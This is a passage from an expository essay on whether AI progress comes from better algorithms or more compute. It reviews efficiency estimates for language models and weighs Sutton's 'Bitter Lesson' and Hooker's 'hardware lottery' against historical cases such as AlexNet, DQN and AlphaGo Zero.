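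### Estimates from language models

Newer estimates mostly concern language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of a text. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) analysed hundreds of published models and estimated a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. It assumed that a better method saves the same fraction of compute in small and large training runs, because the data showed little sign that the fraction changes with the size of the run.

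In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this assumption by experiment. They removed modern improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same result. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the modern design would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM network, but the actual figure was 7.9. As in Karpathy's experiment, the improvements overlapped. Even with generous allowances for improvements they had not tested, the researchers could explain less than a 100-fold gain at this scale.

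They then trained transformers and LSTM networks of several sizes. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at an easy target but 29 times as efficient at a harder one, so its advantage grew with the amount of compute. They extended this trend to 1.3 × 10²² operations, about the usual scale of a notable model in 2023, though the largest models used far more:

| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
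| From LSTM to an early transformer | 352 times |
| Better balance between network size and amount of data | 3.7 times |
| Everything else | 2.6 times |
| Total | about 3,360 times |

The experiments provide much stronger evidence that the gains depend on scale than they do for the size of the total gain. The largest network tested had 29 million weights, about half as many as AlexNet, and the total depends on the trend holding for runs hundreds of thousands of times larger. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that better-tuned LSTM networks might have narrowed the gap.

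If gains depend on scale, the measured speed of progress also depends on which model is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that all share the same design, so nothing new is invented along the way. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM network, but it doesn't grow at all when measured against a slightly simpler transformer, because they are always twice as efficient. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that AI companies largely avoid this distortion because they probably compare their methods with those from a few months earlier, not a decade earlier.

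*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates dependence on scale with an extreme model, in which A is the quality of the methods and T the training compute:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

If A is 100 and T is 10, the capability is 10 × 10 = 100. Doubling A changes nothing, because there is too little compute to use the better methods. Doubling T raises the capability to 400. The paper also offers another explanation for Gundlach and colleagues' result. Researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. With less compute, they might have worked on methods that help small networks.

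Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the speed of progress from test scores instead. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability, on which a model scores 50% on a test whose difficulty equals its capability. They then fitted this formula:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here ln is the natural logarithm, k is the benefit of more compute, and b is the quality of the methods. Comparing models of different sizes from the same family, which share their methods and differ mainly in compute, gave an average k of 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The logarithm of the compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by 0.297 / 0.168 = 1.77 a year, so each year the same capability needed about a sixth as much compute as the year before.

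Their estimate is very uncertain because it rests on three families. One family alone gives a factor of about 4 and another about 20, and the full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. The formula also assumes that better methods help equally at every scale, which Gundlach and colleagues' experiments contradict.

The strongest recent claim for better methods comes from Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, who writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a model from July 2025, used 5 × 10²⁶.

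Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Better methods also depend on compute, because finding one takes many experiments. Estimates of training compute usually leave these experiments out. Sevilla and colleagues counted only the final training run of each system, which for AlexNet omits about a year of Krizhevsky's trial runs.

### Sutton's case for general methods

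Richard Sutton, who developed the temporal-difference method behind TD-Gammon, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that can use more computation work best in the long run, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers prefer to build their own knowledge of a subject into their programs. This helps at first, but the gains level off, and eventually a program with less built-in knowledge and more computation outperforms theirs. Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computation, and took his examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

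AlexNet's victory over hand-designed features and the history of Go both fit this argument well. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games and outperformed AlphaGo, which had started from them. In backgammon, Tesauro's hand-made features still helped, but a program that learned by self-play from the raw board had already matched the one that learned from an expert using those features.

A lack of computing power does not explain well why the networks of the 1960s failed to learn exclusive-or. The network that learned it in 1985 had seven weights and biases and made 558 sweeps through four patterns, or roughly 100,000 operations. Epoch AI estimates that Rosenblatt's first perceptron used several times as many. Its estimate for a 1960 perceptron, 7.2 × 10⁸ operations, is slightly above its estimate for the 1986 backpropagation experiments. Researchers in the 1960s therefore had enough computing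 power to train a small hidden layer, but they lacked a method for doing so.

Sutton counts convolutional networks as general methods because they contain so little knowledge about images, but that knowledge helps them a great deal. Their designers built in the fact that a stroke looks the same wherever it appears, which reduced the number of weights and training examples the networks needed. Even the small LeNet-1 easily beat fully connected networks on MNIST.

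How much credit better methods deserve for AlphaGo Zero's success depends on how much training compute it used, which is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol used 1.9 × 10²¹ operations. If AlphaGo Zero used 6.5 × 10²⁰, it surpassed that version with about a third of the compute, and better methods would deserve most of the credit. If it used more than 10²³, it had over 50 times as much compute as the older version, and Sutton's explanation might be enough.

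More computing also did little for DQN in Montezuma's Revenge, because random play almost never reached the first reward. Agent57 needed both a new method, the bonus for novelty, and an enormous amount of play. Sutton could reply that the bonus is a general method too. His argument is also hard to refute because he could answer most counterexamples by saying that the long run has not yet arrived.

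### Hooker's hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that an idea can succeed because it suits the hardware and software of its time, rather than because it is better than its rivals. Her main example is neural networks. Backpropagation and convolutional networks existed by the 1980s, but ordinary processors were poorly suited to doing thousands of simple calculations at once, and the programming language LISP and the machines built for it favoured symbolic AI. Neural networks recovered after researchers began using graphics chips developed for video games. Hooker worried that chips designed for today's networks would make it even more expensive to try anything different.

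The 23 years between the zip-code network and AlexNet are good evidence that progress had to wait for faster hardware, since AlexNet was impractical to train without graphics cards. DQN may have had to wait too. Training the 2013 version used about 1,000 times as many operations as training LeNet-5, which took two to three days. On 1998 hardware, training DQN would have taken about seven years, so earlier researchers could hardly have found its techniques by trial and error.

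The 1960s fit this explanation less well. Researchers had hardware built specifically for neural networks, including Rosenblatt's motor-driven resistors, Widrow's electroplated resistors and the magnetic cores of MINOS. The approach still failed because nobody could train more than one layer.

Support vector machines became popular in the 1990s because they were easier to train than neural networks, although the standard version needed far more arithmetic than LeNet-5 to recognize a digit. TD-Gammon ran on an ordinary IBM workstation.

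The transformer's advantage over LSTM networks partly supports Hooker. A transformer can process all the words of a training text at once, whereas an LSTM network has to take them in order, which wastes much of a graphics processor's capacity. But Gundlach and colleagues compared the two by the number of operations rather than by time, and the transformer still did much better. Its fit with the hardware therefore can't fully explain its advantage, although that fit may have led researchers to give transformers years of tuning that LSTM networks never received.

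Both arguments leave out labelled data, which AlexNet needed as much as it needed graphics cards. By 2009 Raina and colleagues could train a network larger than AlexNet on a graphics processor, but the photographs that such a network later learned from had been sorted by people by hand.
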